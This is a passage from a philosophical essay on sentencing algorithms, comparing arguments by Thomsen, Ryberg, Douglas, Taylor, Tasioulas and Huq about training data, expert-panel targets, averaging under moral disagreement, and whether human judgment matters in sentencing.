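The same doubts about past sentences affect how a developer should build an algorithm. Thomsen explains that machine learning works well when we have many examples with known answers but don't know how the facts of each case determine the answer. A program can learn to predict rain because anybody can check whether it rained. Records of past cases show which sentences the courts gave, but not which sentences were just. If courts have over-punished for decades, a program trained on their records will at best reproduce the injustice slightly more efficiently and consistently.

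Thomsen thinks it would be pointless for a developer to replace each unjust sentence in the old cases with the just one and train a program on the corrected set. To correct the sentences, she would have to apply a theory of just sentencing, and the program could learn only an imitation of that theory. He recommends programming the theory by hand instead. A judge would still tell the program such things as whether there were mitigating circumstances, and the program would weigh them.

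This seems too quick in one respect, because people can often judge a particular case well without being able to state the rule they follow, as a wine taster can rank wines without a theory of wine. If thoughtful people sentenced the old cases one by one, a program might find a pattern in their judgements that nobody had written down. That would be worth doing if their judgements were more reliable than the available theories.

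The shortage of numbers is also a problem for programming by hand. Thomsen argues that theories of just sentencing specify which facts matter, such as the harm the offender did, and which don't, such as his hair colour. But a program has to convert the harm into a sentence in months. If the theory gives no figure, the programmer must make one up or take it from past sentences, and taking it from past sentences repeats the old injustices.

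Ryberg presents the choice of data as a dilemma. A database of real sentences would be practical, but if those sentences are far from what they should be, an algorithm trained on them might not improve anything. A database of ideal sentences would give the algorithm the right model to follow, but somebody would first have to decide how severely to punish each type of crime, and judges would then have to work out the appropriate sentence in a great many cases. The database would have to be large because a small one, as Uri Schild warned in his work on early sentencing software, might group violent professional bank robbers with purse snatchers.

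Ryberg thinks that even if judges did all this work, courts could hardly use the result. Legislatures set the framework for sentencing, and they would not accept an algorithm that suddenly overturned it.

The political half of the dilemma is a reason to doubt that courts will adopt the better algorithm, not that it is better. A reformer may also have options between the two databases. She could train an algorithm only on the sentences of a court's more lenient judges. Serving judges would have imposed every sentence in the data, so nobody could call the result a revolution, and if courts generally over-punish, it would be a step in the right direction. She would have to check that those judges had not simply heard less serious cases, and the algorithm would still copy any prejudice they shared.

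Thomsen fears that politicians who win votes by promising harsher punishment would influence the algorithm's design, making it at least as severe as the present system. Judges often soften the laws that such politicians pass, and an automated system would remove that protection. Although he thinks a well-designed algorithm would come closer to just sentences than judges do, he concludes that we may be obliged not to try to build one. This conclusion depends on the country, because where judges are harsher than the legislature, removing their discretion would make sentences more lenient.

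### A utilitarian case and a pluralist one

Some philosophers pick a theory and work out what follows from it. Bračanović applies Peter Singer's utilitarianism, whose principle of equal consideration of interests gives similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. He uses "sentencing algorithms" to mean tools that predict reoffending for parole decisions, so his conclusions concern release, not the length of the original sentence.

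Bračanović gives the example of Mr Blue, an armed robber whose parole board follows an algorithm's recommendation not to release him. Mr Blue has a strong interest in freedom and would like the board to consider him as an individual. Potential victims have an equally serious interest in not being robbed. Bračanović argues that a court must look closely at the individual to establish guilt, but that any forecast of what a person will do relies on patterns among similar people, whether a machine or a board makes it. He says the algorithm will save time and be at least as accurate as the board.

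The point about forecasts is good and removes one common reason for preferring the board. The claim about the worst case is much weaker, because the PSA misclassified more defendants than unaided judges did. Even an equally accurate algorithm could do more harm than the board if its mix of errors were worse.

Bračanović adds that a fair conviction may reduce the weight of an offender's interests. He compares this with Singer's example of two earthquake victims and two doses of morphine, where the person in agony should get both doses and the person in mild pain none. But those victims differ in how much they suffer, whereas a conviction doesn't make a month in prison any less unpleasant. A utilitarian who discounts the prisoner's suffering because he is guilty therefore seems to rely on a retributivist idea.

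Bračanović doesn't say how well an algorithm must perform to be worth adopting, only that thresholds tend to emerge over time, as they did in aviation and medicine. That may be true of what institutions will accept, but it doesn't provide a standard for telling whether they were right to accept it.

*Beyond “Fairness”* (Sabera, 2025) proposes using two theories for different tasks. Negative retributivism, which holds that nobody may be punished more than they deserve, would govern punishment and policing. A consequentialism limited by individual rights would guide long-term policies to prevent crime, such as providing education and reducing poverty. Where the two conflict, negative retributivism would take precedence. Algorithms could help governments find the causes of crime, but courts could not use predictions to justify punishing anyone.

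Sabera bases people's right to be treated as individuals on autonomy. A court may hold a man responsible for what he has chosen to do, but it must also recognise that he can reflect on his violent impulses and control them. Adding prison time because a tool predicts that he won't control them would treat him as unable to. Sabera applies this even to a convict who seems likely to incite genocide, but accepts that the state may, in rare cases, detain people because of dangerous things they have done.

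Under this division of labour, a program that adds six months to a burglar's sentence because of his risk score clearly fails, however accurate the score is. The verdict is less secure if the longer sentence is still within what the burglar deserves, because Sabera agrees that negative retributivism leaves room for some concern with future effects. The objection to that increase then has to come from autonomy, and people who don't share Sabera's view of autonomy may see nothing wrong with adding the six months.

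The proposal also does little to help choose between two algorithms that both ignore risk. Sabera requires both ordinal and absolute proportionality, and gives a $10,000 fine for theft and a year in prison for murder as possible examples of the wrong severity. Such examples rule out extreme sentences but don't show whether a sentence should be six months or seven.

### How much precision a comparison needs

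Deciding between six months and seven is an unusually hard case, and a court may often need to know much less. To tell which of two sentences is closer to the deserved one, it only needs to know whether the deserved sentence is above or below their midpoint. If a judge gives a burglar eight months and an algorithm gives him six, the algorithm is closer whenever he deserves less than seven. A theory that could only place the deserved sentence somewhere between two and six months would be enough to show that the algorithm is closer.

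The same reasoning works if over-punishment is the worse error. Let a month too many be *k* times as bad as a month too few. The shorter sentence *s* is then better than the longer sentence *l* when the deserved term is below

(*s* + *k* × *l*) / (1 + *k*).

With sentences of six and eight months and a *k* of 3, the boundary is 7.5 months. The more a court worries about over-punishment, the more often the shorter sentence is better, and the less the court needs to know about what the burglar deserves.

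Ryberg allows for easy cases, and the abstract of *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* says only that we lack the necessary ethical resources "to a large extent". He would reply to the midpoint argument that algorithms under serious consideration will differ by small amounts, so their midpoints will fall where theories of punishment give no answer. Small differences also add up to about 833 years in prison if two algorithms differ by a month for each of 10,000 burglars.

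That reply is strong when comparing two algorithms trained on the same records, but weaker when comparing an algorithm with a judge, because judges differ so much from one another. Suppose again that two judges give 12 and 24 months for the same drug offence and an algorithm gives 18. A theory would only have to imply that such offenders deserve less than 21 months to show that the algorithm improved on the harsher judge.

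Rough knowledge can help even with the three offenders. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the months that A, B and C deserve. α has the smaller sum of squares only if 3*b* is greater than *a* + *c* + 1.5. Since all the sentences are too severe, *b* must be less than 3. Anyone who accepts that A deserves at least one month and C at least seven can therefore prefer β without knowing what B deserves.

This works only for someone who has already decided to square the excesses, and more precise theories of desert would not settle whether she should. Even if she knew exactly what sentences A, B and C deserved, she would still have to decide whether sparing B three months justifies giving A and C an extra month each.

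## Comparing algorithms when theories of punishment disagree

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has proposed a way to compare sentencing algorithms without first deciding which theory of punishment is right. He would ask experts with different views what sentence each favours, and treat the mean or median answer as the target. Douglas was replying to Ryberg's claim that courts have no usable standard for many such comparisons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms*, Ryberg (2024) praises the idea but thinks it leaves the main problem unsolved.

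### The Expert Agreement Criterion

The procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a range of cases and a panel of experts who hold different views about punishment.
2. Ask each expert for the best sentence in each case.
3. Take the mean or median of their answers as the target for that case.
4. Measure how far each algorithm's sentences are from the targets across all the cases.

Algorithm α is preferable to β for those cases if and only if α's sentences are closer overall to the targets. Douglas calls this the Expert Agreement Criterion, although it does not require the experts to agree with one another.

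Douglas offers the criterion as a heuristic for finding the right answer, not as an account of what makes an answer right. A panel's target of ten months for a burglary doesn't make ten months just, and every expert on the panel could be wrong. He claims only that the criterion is very likely to identify the ethically better algorithm, so a single case in which the panel goes wrong doesn't refute him. A critic has to show that the heuristic often fails, or that nobody has good reason to expect it to succeed.

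Ryberg sees comparing algorithms by their overall closeness to the panel's targets as having a major advantage over his own over-punishment criterion, which cannot rank two algorithms when each is harsher than the other for some offender. In his earlier example of three offenders, β's sentences total one month less than α's, so β is closer overall whenever the panel's targets are all below both algorithms' sentences.

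Somebody still has to decide how to add up the distances. Suppose the target is 6 months for a theft and 240 months for a murder. α gives 12 and 240, and β gives 6 and 228. α is off by a total of 6 months and β by 12, so α is closer, although it doubles the thief's sentence. If we measure each distance as a percentage of the target, β is much closer. β is also closer if the test includes a hundred thefts for every murder, as a real court's caseload might.

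### Mean or median

Suppose three experts favour 12, 12 and 36 months for the same robbery. The median is 12 and the mean is 20. One algorithm recommends 13 months and another recommends 20.

| | 13 months | 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 1 | 8 |
| Distance from the mean | 7 | 0 |
| Experts whose own figure is closer to it | 2 | 1 |
| Total distance from the three experts | 25 | 32 |
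| Total squared distance from the three experts | 531 | 384 |

The first algorithm does better when judged against the median, and the second does better against the mean. The last two rows show why, since the median minimizes the total distance from the experts' answers and the mean minimizes the total squared distance. Choosing between the median and the mean therefore requires deciding how much weight to give large departures relative to small ones, the same question that arises in matching judges who disagree.

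In a single case, the median works like a vote. Whichever of two sentences is closer to the median is also closer to the figures that at least half of the experts favour. The mean lacks this property, and in the example, using it overrules two of the three experts. The mean is also easier to manipulate. If the third expert exaggerates and says 60 months, the mean rises to 28 but the median stays at 12.

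Researchers who score language models on legal tasks have faced the same choice between the median and the mean. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that give legal advice, takes the median of three assessors' scores. If two assessors give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1, while the mean is 2/3, a score that none of them gave.

The mean and median of real sentences can be far apart. In *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople*, participants sentenced a parent in a fatal child abuse case. Among the laypeople, 57% chose 20 years, the longest term the questionnaire allowed, so their median was 20 years, but their mean was 17.3. An algorithm that recommended 17 years would therefore score better than one that recommended 19 if the benchmark were the mean, but worse if it were the median. The judges' mean was 14.68 years, more than five years below the sentence that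 48% of them chose.

Whoever selects the panel also influences the result. If a fourth expert who favours 36 months joins the three above, the median and the mean are both 24, so the algorithm that recommends 20 months wins whichever is used. A panel that mirrored the profession would give popular theories the most influence. It would probably have been mostly utilitarian in 1960 and mostly retributivist in 1990, so the target for the same robbery might have changed a great deal.

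### Prison for some experts and a fine for others

Ryberg objects that experts disagree about the kind of punishment as well as its severity. If one expert recommends prison and another a community order, no number of months lies halfway between their answers. This problem affects most of a court's work. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling report in *Enhancing the Measurement of Sentence Severity through Expert Knowledge Elicitation* that prison terms are only about 7% of the sentences in England and Wales.

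One remedy is to put every kind of sentence on one scale of severity. In 2018, Pina-Sánchez and Gosling brought together six practitioners and researchers and asked how often one sentence could be more punitive than another, and what proportion of offenders would prefer it. The group discussed 30 pairs of sentences, each until they agreed on an estimate. The statistical model behind the scale treats the severity of each kind of sentence as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of cases in which A is more severe than B is then

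Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)],

where Φ converts the number in brackets into a proportion. Suppose community orders are more severe than fines 80% of the time, which requires the number in brackets to be 0.84. The usual version of the model gives each curve a variance of a half, so the two means are 0.84 apart. But the six experts all thought that some kinds of sentence vary much more in severity than others. If the standard deviation for community orders is twice that for fines, the same 80% puts the means 1.33 apart.

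A panel could use such a scale to average a fine and a prison term. The result would depend on the assumptions about spread, but it wouldn't be meaningless. But the scale can't settle whether prison is acceptable at all. An expert who recommends a community order because she thinks prison is wrong for burglars would not accept a short prison term just because it is no more severe than the order.

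The panel could instead vote on the kind of punishment before fixing the amount. Suppose two of five experts want a community order and the others want prison terms of 12, 18 and 24 months. Prison wins the vote, and the median among those who want it is 18 months. If the two community orders are counted as zero months, the median of all five is 12 months. Voting first excludes the two lenient experts from the choice of term, while taking the median of all five treats a community order as no punishment.

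Two prison terms of equal length can differ in how painful they are. *Ben Crewe on the Bench?* considers how courts could use the criminologist Ben Crewe's account of the pains of imprisonment, which has several dimensions besides length. A court might score each dimension from 1 to 10 and derive a suitable length from the scores. The paper concedes that this would be arbitrary but says that, for someone who cares how the offender experiences the punishment, it would be less arbitrary than looking only at length.

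Ryberg's objection therefore succeeds against a simple average of months, and severity scales only partly solve the problem. The objection is weakest when both algorithms recommend prison and the experts are willing to say how long the term should be if the court will imprison the offender anyway.

### When an average is evidence

Suppose a consequentialist thinks the right sentence for some crime is one year in prison and a retributivist thinks it is three. Ryberg asks whether an algorithm that recommends two years is any closer to the right answer. This compromise is wrong according to both theories.

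An average is good evidence when people estimate the same quantity and make independent mistakes. If nine surveyors measure the length of a field and each is typically off by 6 metres, their average is typically off by 2 metres.

Legal experts are sometimes in the same position as the surveyors. In *JPO* (2026), three experts checked the reasoning of three versions of a language model on 800 criminal cases, without knowing which version had produced it. On the step that predicted the sentence, the versions scored 0.28, 0.47 and 0.70 out of 1. The experts agreed substantially, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were checking predictions in cases that already had a judgment, so one expert's mistake could cancel out another's.

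The consequentialist and the retributivist disagree about what makes a sentence right, so their recommendations are not two imperfect estimates of the same thing. If one theory recommends one year and the other three, and each has an even chance of being true, a two-year sentence is certain to be one year off. A one-year sentence is either exactly right or two years off, so its average error is also one year. The two-year sentence rules out the larger mistake, which makes it the better choice if a mistake of two years is more than twice as bad as a mistake of one.

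Douglas could reply that his criterion only has to rank two algorithms, but with this panel it does so reliably only when the experts agree on the ranking, and then no average is needed. With a target of 24 months, an algorithm that gives 24 beats one that gives 60, and both experts would agree. But when the choice is between 20 months and 30, the target favours 20, which is the better sentence if the consequentialist is right and the worse one if the retributivist is.

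Douglas's case is stronger for larger panels. Suppose two consequentialists recommend 10 and 14 months, and two retributivists recommend 34 and 38. The averages, 12 and 36 months, are probably better estimates of what each theory implies than any one expert's figure. But averaging 12 and 36 still gives a compromise between the two theories. So his claim that the criterion is very likely to find the better algorithm is plausible when experts disagree because they make mistakes in applying a theory, but not when they disagree because they hold different theories.

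The mistakes also have to be independent. Poama's *AI-assisted Penal Sentencing* raises an "epistemic free-riding" objection to proposals that judges adjust their sentences to other judges' average or most common sentence. A similar worry applies to Douglas's panel, because an expert who copies a colleague's figure adds no evidence. Ten retributivists who all rely on the same book may add little more evidence than one of them would.

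### Experts who can't name a figure

Ryberg thinks his most important objection may be that many experts have no figure to average. Consequentialists often lack the evidence to derive one, and retributivists lack a theory that converts desert into months.

An expert who has to fill in a form will usually give a number, but it may not come from her theory of punishment. A judge interviewed for *The challenges of being imperfect* described looking up the sentences that people with longer records had received and then going by "some sort of intuition". In *Punishment after Life*, the sentences that participants recommended clustered at multiples of five, and the paper cites earlier research in which judges also favoured round numbers. An expert who writes "five years" may only mean "several years", so a target made of such answers is too imprecise to rank two algorithms whose sentences differ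 by a month.

People may rank things more consistently than they assign numbers to them. Pina-Sánchez and Gosling cite a study in which participants estimated the risk of arrest in various situations. Each participant ranked the risks consistently, but the percentages they gave were arbitrary.

A panel could therefore ask experts for ranges. Suppose three experts can only narrow the right sentence to 6 to 18 months, 10 to 24 months, and 12 to 36 months. Whatever exact figure each would have given, the median must lie between 10 and 24 months, the medians of the lower and upper ends. If one algorithm recommends 20 months and another recommends 36, the first is certainly closer to the median, because the halfway point between them is 28. If they recommend 12 and 20 months, the ranges don't show which is closer, and the panel should say so.

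Another option is to show the experts both recommendations, without saying which algorithm produced each, and ask which is better. The experts don't have to name a figure, and they can compare a fine with a prison term. But when the kinds of punishment differ, majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three experts rank the punishments from best to worst. The first ranks them fine, community order, prison; the second, community order, prison, fine; and the third, prison, fine, community order. Two of the three prefer a fine to a community order, two prefer a community order to prison, and two prefer prison to a fine.

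These methods answer Ryberg's objection when the algorithms recommend very different sentences. But if the sentences differ by only a few weeks, an expert whose theory can't produce a specific sentence length usually can't say which of the two is better either.

### Requiring every theory to agree

A more cautious rule would avoid averaging and prefer an algorithm only when every credible theory ranks it higher. If three theories recommend 12, 20 and 36 months, an algorithm that gives 40 months is better than one that gives 60, because all three favour the shorter sentence. The rule does not settle the choice between 13 months and 20, because the theories disagree about which is better.

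The over-punishment criterion is a special case of this rule. If both sentences are too long under every credible theory, the shorter one is better under all of them.

Thomsen doubts that courts will often find a sentence that is at least as good as every alternative under every plausible theory of punishment. But comparing two sentences requires less agreement than finding the best one. A utilitarian and almost any retributivist would judge a four-year term for shoplifting to be worse than a four-month term.

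The difficulty is deciding which theories are credible. A single theory on which every burglar should get ten years can block a change that all the others support, so a court that accepts fewer theories as credible can reach a verdict in more comparisons. When there is no verdict on whether an algorithm should replace a judge, the judge stays, and people continue to serve whatever sentences she gives.

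### Weighting theories by probability

A court could instead weight theories by their probability, as Thomsen suggests, and not simply follow the most likely one. In his example, a judge thinks consequentialism has a 55% chance of being true and deontology, a family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, a 45% chance. One possible sentence is very slightly better according to her consequentialist theory but horrendous according to her deontological one. Thomsen thinks she should avoid that sentence, since she would give up very little if consequentialism is true.

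For each possible sentence, the judge multiplies how good or bad it is under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, then adds the results. This works only if she can compare how bad a mistake is under one theory with how bad a mistake is under another. Suppose the right sentence for a robbery is 12 months under a consequentialist theory, which has a 60% chance of being true, and 36 months under a retributivist theory, which has a 40% chance. Let *u* be the badness of each month too many if the first theory is true, and *v* the badness of each month too few if the second is true. A sentence of 36 months has an expected badness of 0.6 × 24 × *u*, and a sentence of 12 months has an expected badness of 0.4 × 24 × *v*. The shorter sentence is better only if *v* is less than 1.5 times *u*.

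Consequentialists count suffering and crime, while retributivists count how far a punishment falls short of what the offender deserves, and neither theory supplies a ratio for converting one into the other. The surveys that compare a day in jail with being the victim of a crime don't supply one either, because they measure only harms to people.

One option is to rescale each theory's measure of badness so that its worst possible sentence scores 1. Suppose the law allows 0 to 60 months for a robbery, and the consequentialist prefers 12 months while the retributivist prefers 36. The worst sentence is 48 months from the consequentialist's preference and 36 months from the retributivist's, so each month of difference counts 1/48 on the first scale and 1/36 on the second. If we give the consequentialist theory a 60% chance of being right and the retributivist theory 40%, the expected badness is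 0.30 for 36 months and 0.27 for 12 months, so 12 months is better. If the legislature raises the maximum to 72 months, each month counts only 1/60 on the consequentialist's scale, and the expected badness of 36 months falls to 0.24. Now 36 months is better, even though nobody's views about robbery have changed and neither theory would ever recommend 72 months.

The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Watamura, Ioku and Wakebe (2022), in *Justification of Sentencing Decisions*, had people read about a case of child neglect and divide 100% among retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. A panel could easily use such a questionnaire, but the answers measure how important people think each aim is in that case. Someone who gives retribution 60% and deterrence 40% may be quite certain that punishment should serve both, so her answer doesn't mean she sees a 40% chance that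 retribution doesn't matter.

Thomsen grants that the method faces serious theoretical challenges and that building a real model would take enormous effort. One advantage is that a court using the method has to write down its assumptions. A judge who settles on a 20-month sentence by feel has also weighed the theories against one another, but nobody can check how.

### Counting sentences within a range

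A court that accepts limiting retributivism could count how many of each algorithm's sentences fall inside the range of deserved punishment. The experts would only have to agree on the ends of the range.

But a simple count ignores the size of the mistakes. Suppose the deserved range for a burglary is 6 to 12 months, and each algorithm sentences 100 burglars. α gives 95 of them sentences inside the range and sends the other 5 to prison for ten years each. β gives 90 of them sentences inside the range and sends the other 10 to prison for 13 months each. α has the higher count, although it imposes 540 undeserved months and β only 10. It would be better to measure how far each sentence is outside the range, counting those inside it as zero.

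That still treats all sentences inside the range as equally good, so it can miss unequal treatment within it. Chouldechova simulated sentences for the Broward County defendants by combining COMPAS scores with the ranges in Pennsylvania's sentencing matrix, which depend on the charge and the offender's record. At every level of offence gravity but one, the average sentences of Black and white defendants differed significantly, a disparity that counting sentences inside the official ranges would not have detected.

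Pennsylvania's ranges were also set by a legislature or commission and may not match what offenders deserve. A strict consequentialist, who rejects desert as a limit on punishment, has no reason to accept them. The method suits a court that has already adopted limiting retributivism better than one that wants to stay neutral between theories of punishment.

### Who may set the target

Perhaps experts shouldn't set the target. Philosophers of punishment have no authority to decide how long anyone goes to prison, and voters can't remove them. A legislature, or a sentencing commission it appoints, could publish target sentences, and a court could then prefer the algorithm whose sentences are closer to those targets.

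Legislatures already settle part of the disagreement between theories of punishment. Pennsylvania requires judges to consider a defendant's future dangerousness, as *Forks Over Knives* (2020) notes, which rules out purely backward-looking retributivism as the official standard. The U.S. federal Sentencing Guidelines were once mandatory. *Machine Learning's Role In Sentencing* points out that a legislature could go further and give a sentencing tool exact weights for the facts of a case.

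It isn't always clear which institution has the democratic authority, because an elected government may shelve what an elected Parliament has passed. In 2007, New Zealand's Parliament passed an act to create a Sentencing Council that would issue guidelines. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022), the council never came into existence because a new government from another party objected on constitutional grounds, including judicial independence and the separation of powers.

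A target that follows public opinion may also differ from one set by judges. In the fatal child abuse case, an algorithm that recommended 15 years would be closer to the judges' mean, while one that recommended 17 would be closer to the laypeople's. The choice of who sets the target can therefore decide which algorithm is judged better. Both groups were answering a questionnaire, however, and a legislature that had heard from prison officials and victims might reach a different figure from either.

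The main objection is that a lawful target can be unjust. Thomsen worries about politicians who win votes by promising harsher punishment, and here those politicians would write the targets. The objection to over-criminalisation also applies.

A defender of the democratic answer can accept this, because her claim is about who has the right to decide. People who disagree deeply about punishment still need one set of sentences, and a fair vote may be the only way to choose it that respects everyone. This argument is also the best defence of Douglas's averages where they are only a compromise, but it supports averaging citizens' views better than averaging experts' views. Experts could still tell legislators what a longer term is likely to achieve.

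A legislature can have the authority to set a sentence and still set the wrong one. Suppose a statute requires five years in prison for possessing a gram of a drug. An algorithm that always gives five years agrees perfectly with the statute, while a court may have to reject one that gives six months because that sentence is unlawful. But the first algorithm's perfect score doesn't help a legislator decide whether to repeal the statute, because it only measures agreement with that statute.

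## Whether it matters how the decision is reached

Suppose two men are convicted of burglary and each deserves eight months in prison. One judge reads the file, hears the first man out and gives him eight months. The other judge draws the number eight from a hat and gives the second man the same sentence. The two sentences would rate equally under the standards discussed so far, which cover only the sentence and not how the court arrived at it. Yet the second man seems to have grounds to complain about how his sentence was chosen.

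He is complaining partly about risk, since the hat could just as easily have produced thirty months. A court that used the hat to sentence a hundred burglars would do badly by almost any standard. To test whether the method itself matters, we have to imagine an unusual method that is as reliable as a good judge.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

Taylor (2023), in *Justice by Algorithm*, compares two imaginary judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows a program called ProTRACTOR, which is as good as Judy at finding the appropriate sentence. Taylor thinks that condemnation of the offender is valuable and that Joe's court lacks it.

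Taylor builds on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that punishment expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. This distinguishes a prison term from a parking fine. A state that leaves a serious crime unpunished may seem to condone it, and the victim's self-respect may suffer. Taylor adds that sentencing also expresses condemnation. If a judge chooses a term near the legal maximum because the offender showed no remorse, she implies that his crime was worse than others of the same kind.

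Critics of Feinberg object that prison is too harsh a way to express disapproval when a public statement would do. Taylor's argument avoids this objection because announcing a sentence is not itself harsh treatment. Even someone who thinks the state should punish only to prevent crime could value the condemnation.

According to Taylor, the sentences aren't really Joe's, so he doesn't condemn anyone. A decision is attributable to a person, in Taylor's sense, if she is its author and can answer for it. Suppose ProTRACTOR has a racial bias that nobody could have detected. Joe's sentences will be biased even if he isn't. It would make sense to ask him why he trusts the program, but not why one burglar got ten months and another got eight.

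Taylor's argument allows courts to use algorithms under meaningful public control, which requires people entitled to act for the political community to be responsible for every sentence. This adapts the "meaningful human control" that many people demand over autonomous weapons, and that control might be exercised by a weapon's designers as well as the commander who uses it. A judge who understands the algorithm's recommendation and agrees with it would satisfy Taylor's requirement, and so might a public agency that designed the algorithm.

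Two kinds of algorithm would have difficulty meeting the requirement. The first is a machine-learning model. Its rules come from the data, so there may be nobody responsible for them unless somebody can explain how the model works. The second is an algorithm designed by a private company. The company's priorities may differ from the public's, so the government would have to specify the design closely.

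### Ryberg's reply

Ryberg doubts that sentencing needs to condemn anyone, and he also doubts that Joe fails to condemn. A consequentialist would want evidence that condemnation at sentencing has good effects beyond those of the conviction and the punishment, and Taylor provides none. A retributivist may think that an offender deserves the condemnation that two years in prison expresses. On that view, the offender gets what he deserves by serving the two years, however the court chose the number.

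To test the other claim, Ryberg imagines both judges telling an offender that what he did was wrong and that he will go to prison for a year. The offender and the public hear the same condemnation in both courts. Ryberg looks for something that would make only Judy's genuine, and considers several possibilities:

- Condemnation must be public. But Joe announces his sentences as openly as Judy does, and nobody can observe all of Judy's thinking either.
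- The judge must have a negative attitude to the offender. But judges probably feel little about most petty thefts, and they sometimes pity the offender. Joe also knows what the offender did and may be appalled by it.
- The sentence must come from the judge's own reasoning and values. But some countries set fixed fines for shoplifting, and some American judges impose long terms under "three strikes" laws that they oppose. It is hard to believe that these judges condemn nobody.
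- The judge must speak for the community. But Joe holds the same office as Judy, and following a program doesn't remove him from it.

Ryberg adds an analogy. A president apologises to a minority that the state has mistreated, and an algorithm calculates how much compensation each victim should receive. Nobody would say that the calculation made the apology a sham.

The analogy is convincing about the apology but less so about the amounts. Suppose the algorithm awards one victim $10,000 and another $50,000, and the president has no idea why. She has apologised to both, but the difference between the sums doesn't express any view of hers about who suffered more. Similarly, Joe can sincerely condemn a burglary, but he can't mean anything by giving ten months rather than eight. This is a loss if, as the philosopher Robert Nozick thought, punishment is a way of telling the offender how wrong his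 act was.

Fixed fines and three-strikes laws are good counterexamples to the claim that a sentence must reflect the judge's own reasoning. They do not refute Taylor's requirement of public control, because a legislature chose those penalties. An algorithm that followed a scale written by a public agency would meet the requirement for the same reason. A model trained on past sentences is a harder case, since nobody with public authority may ever have decided that one burglary should get two months more than another.

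Judy's own figures may also mean less than Taylor supposes. If she rounds or goes by intuition, as real judges sometimes do, she might not be able to say why she gave ten months instead of nine.

### What a court owes the defendant

Other writers focus less on the court's message to society than on how it treats the person before it. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate about replacing judges has concentrated on outputs, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and has neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. A decision is explainable if somebody can give the reasons for it, and answerable if somebody can be called on to defend it. Reciprocity is harder to define, but one natural reading is that the judge and the defendant are fellow citizens who live under the same law.

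Tasioulas begins with Plato's comparison of two doctors. One rushes between enslaved patients, prescribing treatment without listening to them or explaining anything. The other treats free people, learns from them about their illness, explains it and treats them only with their consent. Plato's speakers agree that the second is much better. But the example doesn't separate the value of the process from the value of its results, because a doctor who listens probably cures more people, and Plato says the first doctor's method makes patients more hostile.

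Tasioulas also distinguishes decisions that merely conform to a rule from decisions reached by following it. Volokh's persuasion test requires only that a decision appear to follow the rule. An algorithm trained on lawful sentences might stay within the legal maximum without using the maximum in any way. If the legislature lowered the maximum from five years to three, a judge could comply the next morning, but the algorithm might go on recommending four years until somebody changed the algorithm. So even a court that cares only about outputs has some reason to care how an algorithm produces them.

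Tasioulas does not claim that these process values alone settle the question. Justice Kristina Stern replied to him at the Australian Academy of Law's *What's Wrong With AI Judges?* (2025). In her *Commentary On John Tasioulas*, she says that his analysis reinforces many judges' strong intuitions about their work. Judges know what judging involves, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs.

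### A right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) finds no general moral justification for such a right.

Huq considers accuracy first. American courts treat the right to an accurate decision as a right to a procedure that doesn't err too often, which favours whichever decision-maker makes fewer errors. A person may also want to take part in the decision, either because being left out is demoralising or because she can offer facts that would change the prediction, or reasons why the usual rule should not apply to her. Huq doubts that these interests require a human decision-maker.

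Huq also points out that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the data and design the system. The demand must therefore be that a person get involved after the system has been given the case. He asks why this timing should matter. One answer is that the designers can't anticipate everything. A man may have broken into his former home to fetch his daughter's asthma inhaler, and a form that covers only age, charge and criminal record would leave out his reason.

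That objection is strong against a tool with nine inputs but weaker against a language model, which could read the man's statement and change its recommendation in response. A machine could therefore give him a hearing, in the sense of a chance to affect the result. It could also give written reasons and let him correct mistakes in his record. But if he wants another human being to understand what he did and why, only a person can do that. A machine also has no career or reputation at stake, so it can't answer for a decision in that sense, although the agency that runs it can.

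Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. This right would also protect due process, privacy and equality. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?*, he explains why individual appeals are not enough. If mainly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades, and the people who hear the appeals make mistakes, the appeals could make the grades less accurate overall. He proposes reviewing how the system performs across all cases.

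Criminal appeals could be distorted in the same way if mainly defendants with good lawyers appealed. But a system can perform well overall and still be wrong about one person. Huq himself recounts the case of an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake. An official who looked into the result discovered the error, which an audit of the system's average performance might have missed.

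Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He accepts predictions for use at bail and sentencing, so on his view a machine could perhaps estimate a burglar's risk of reoffending but not decide how many months the burglar deserves. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. That description may be too simple for the length of a sentence, because he would exclude machines from moral judgements.

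Solove and Matsumi (2024) give a reason for such an exclusion, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and might never be. Automation also favours facts that are easy to turn into numbers, which can change what the decision is about. If a court scores remorse from 1 to 5, for example, it may start to reward defendants who know what to say. But this argument is partly about outputs, because a machine that ignores relevant considerations will tend to give worse sentences.

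### How transparent judges are

An algorithm may be too complex for anyone to say why it recommended ten months. Chiao, who proposed the tool for making sentences more consistent, replies that judges' reasoning is opaque too. A judge gives reasons, but as Leiden Law Blog points out, they cover only what she considered consciously. If she was harsher because the defendant was Black, she won't write that, and she may not know it.

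Huq makes a similar comparison and adds that some tests are possible only with machines. Suppose a court runs an algorithm on a burglar's file and gets ten months, then changes one entry to say that he has a job and gets eight. The court now knows that having a job lowers the algorithm's result by two months in this case. Nobody can do this with a judge, because she can't forget the first file before she reads the second. Researchers can give different versions of a case to different judges, but they learn about judges in general, not about the one who sentenced this man.

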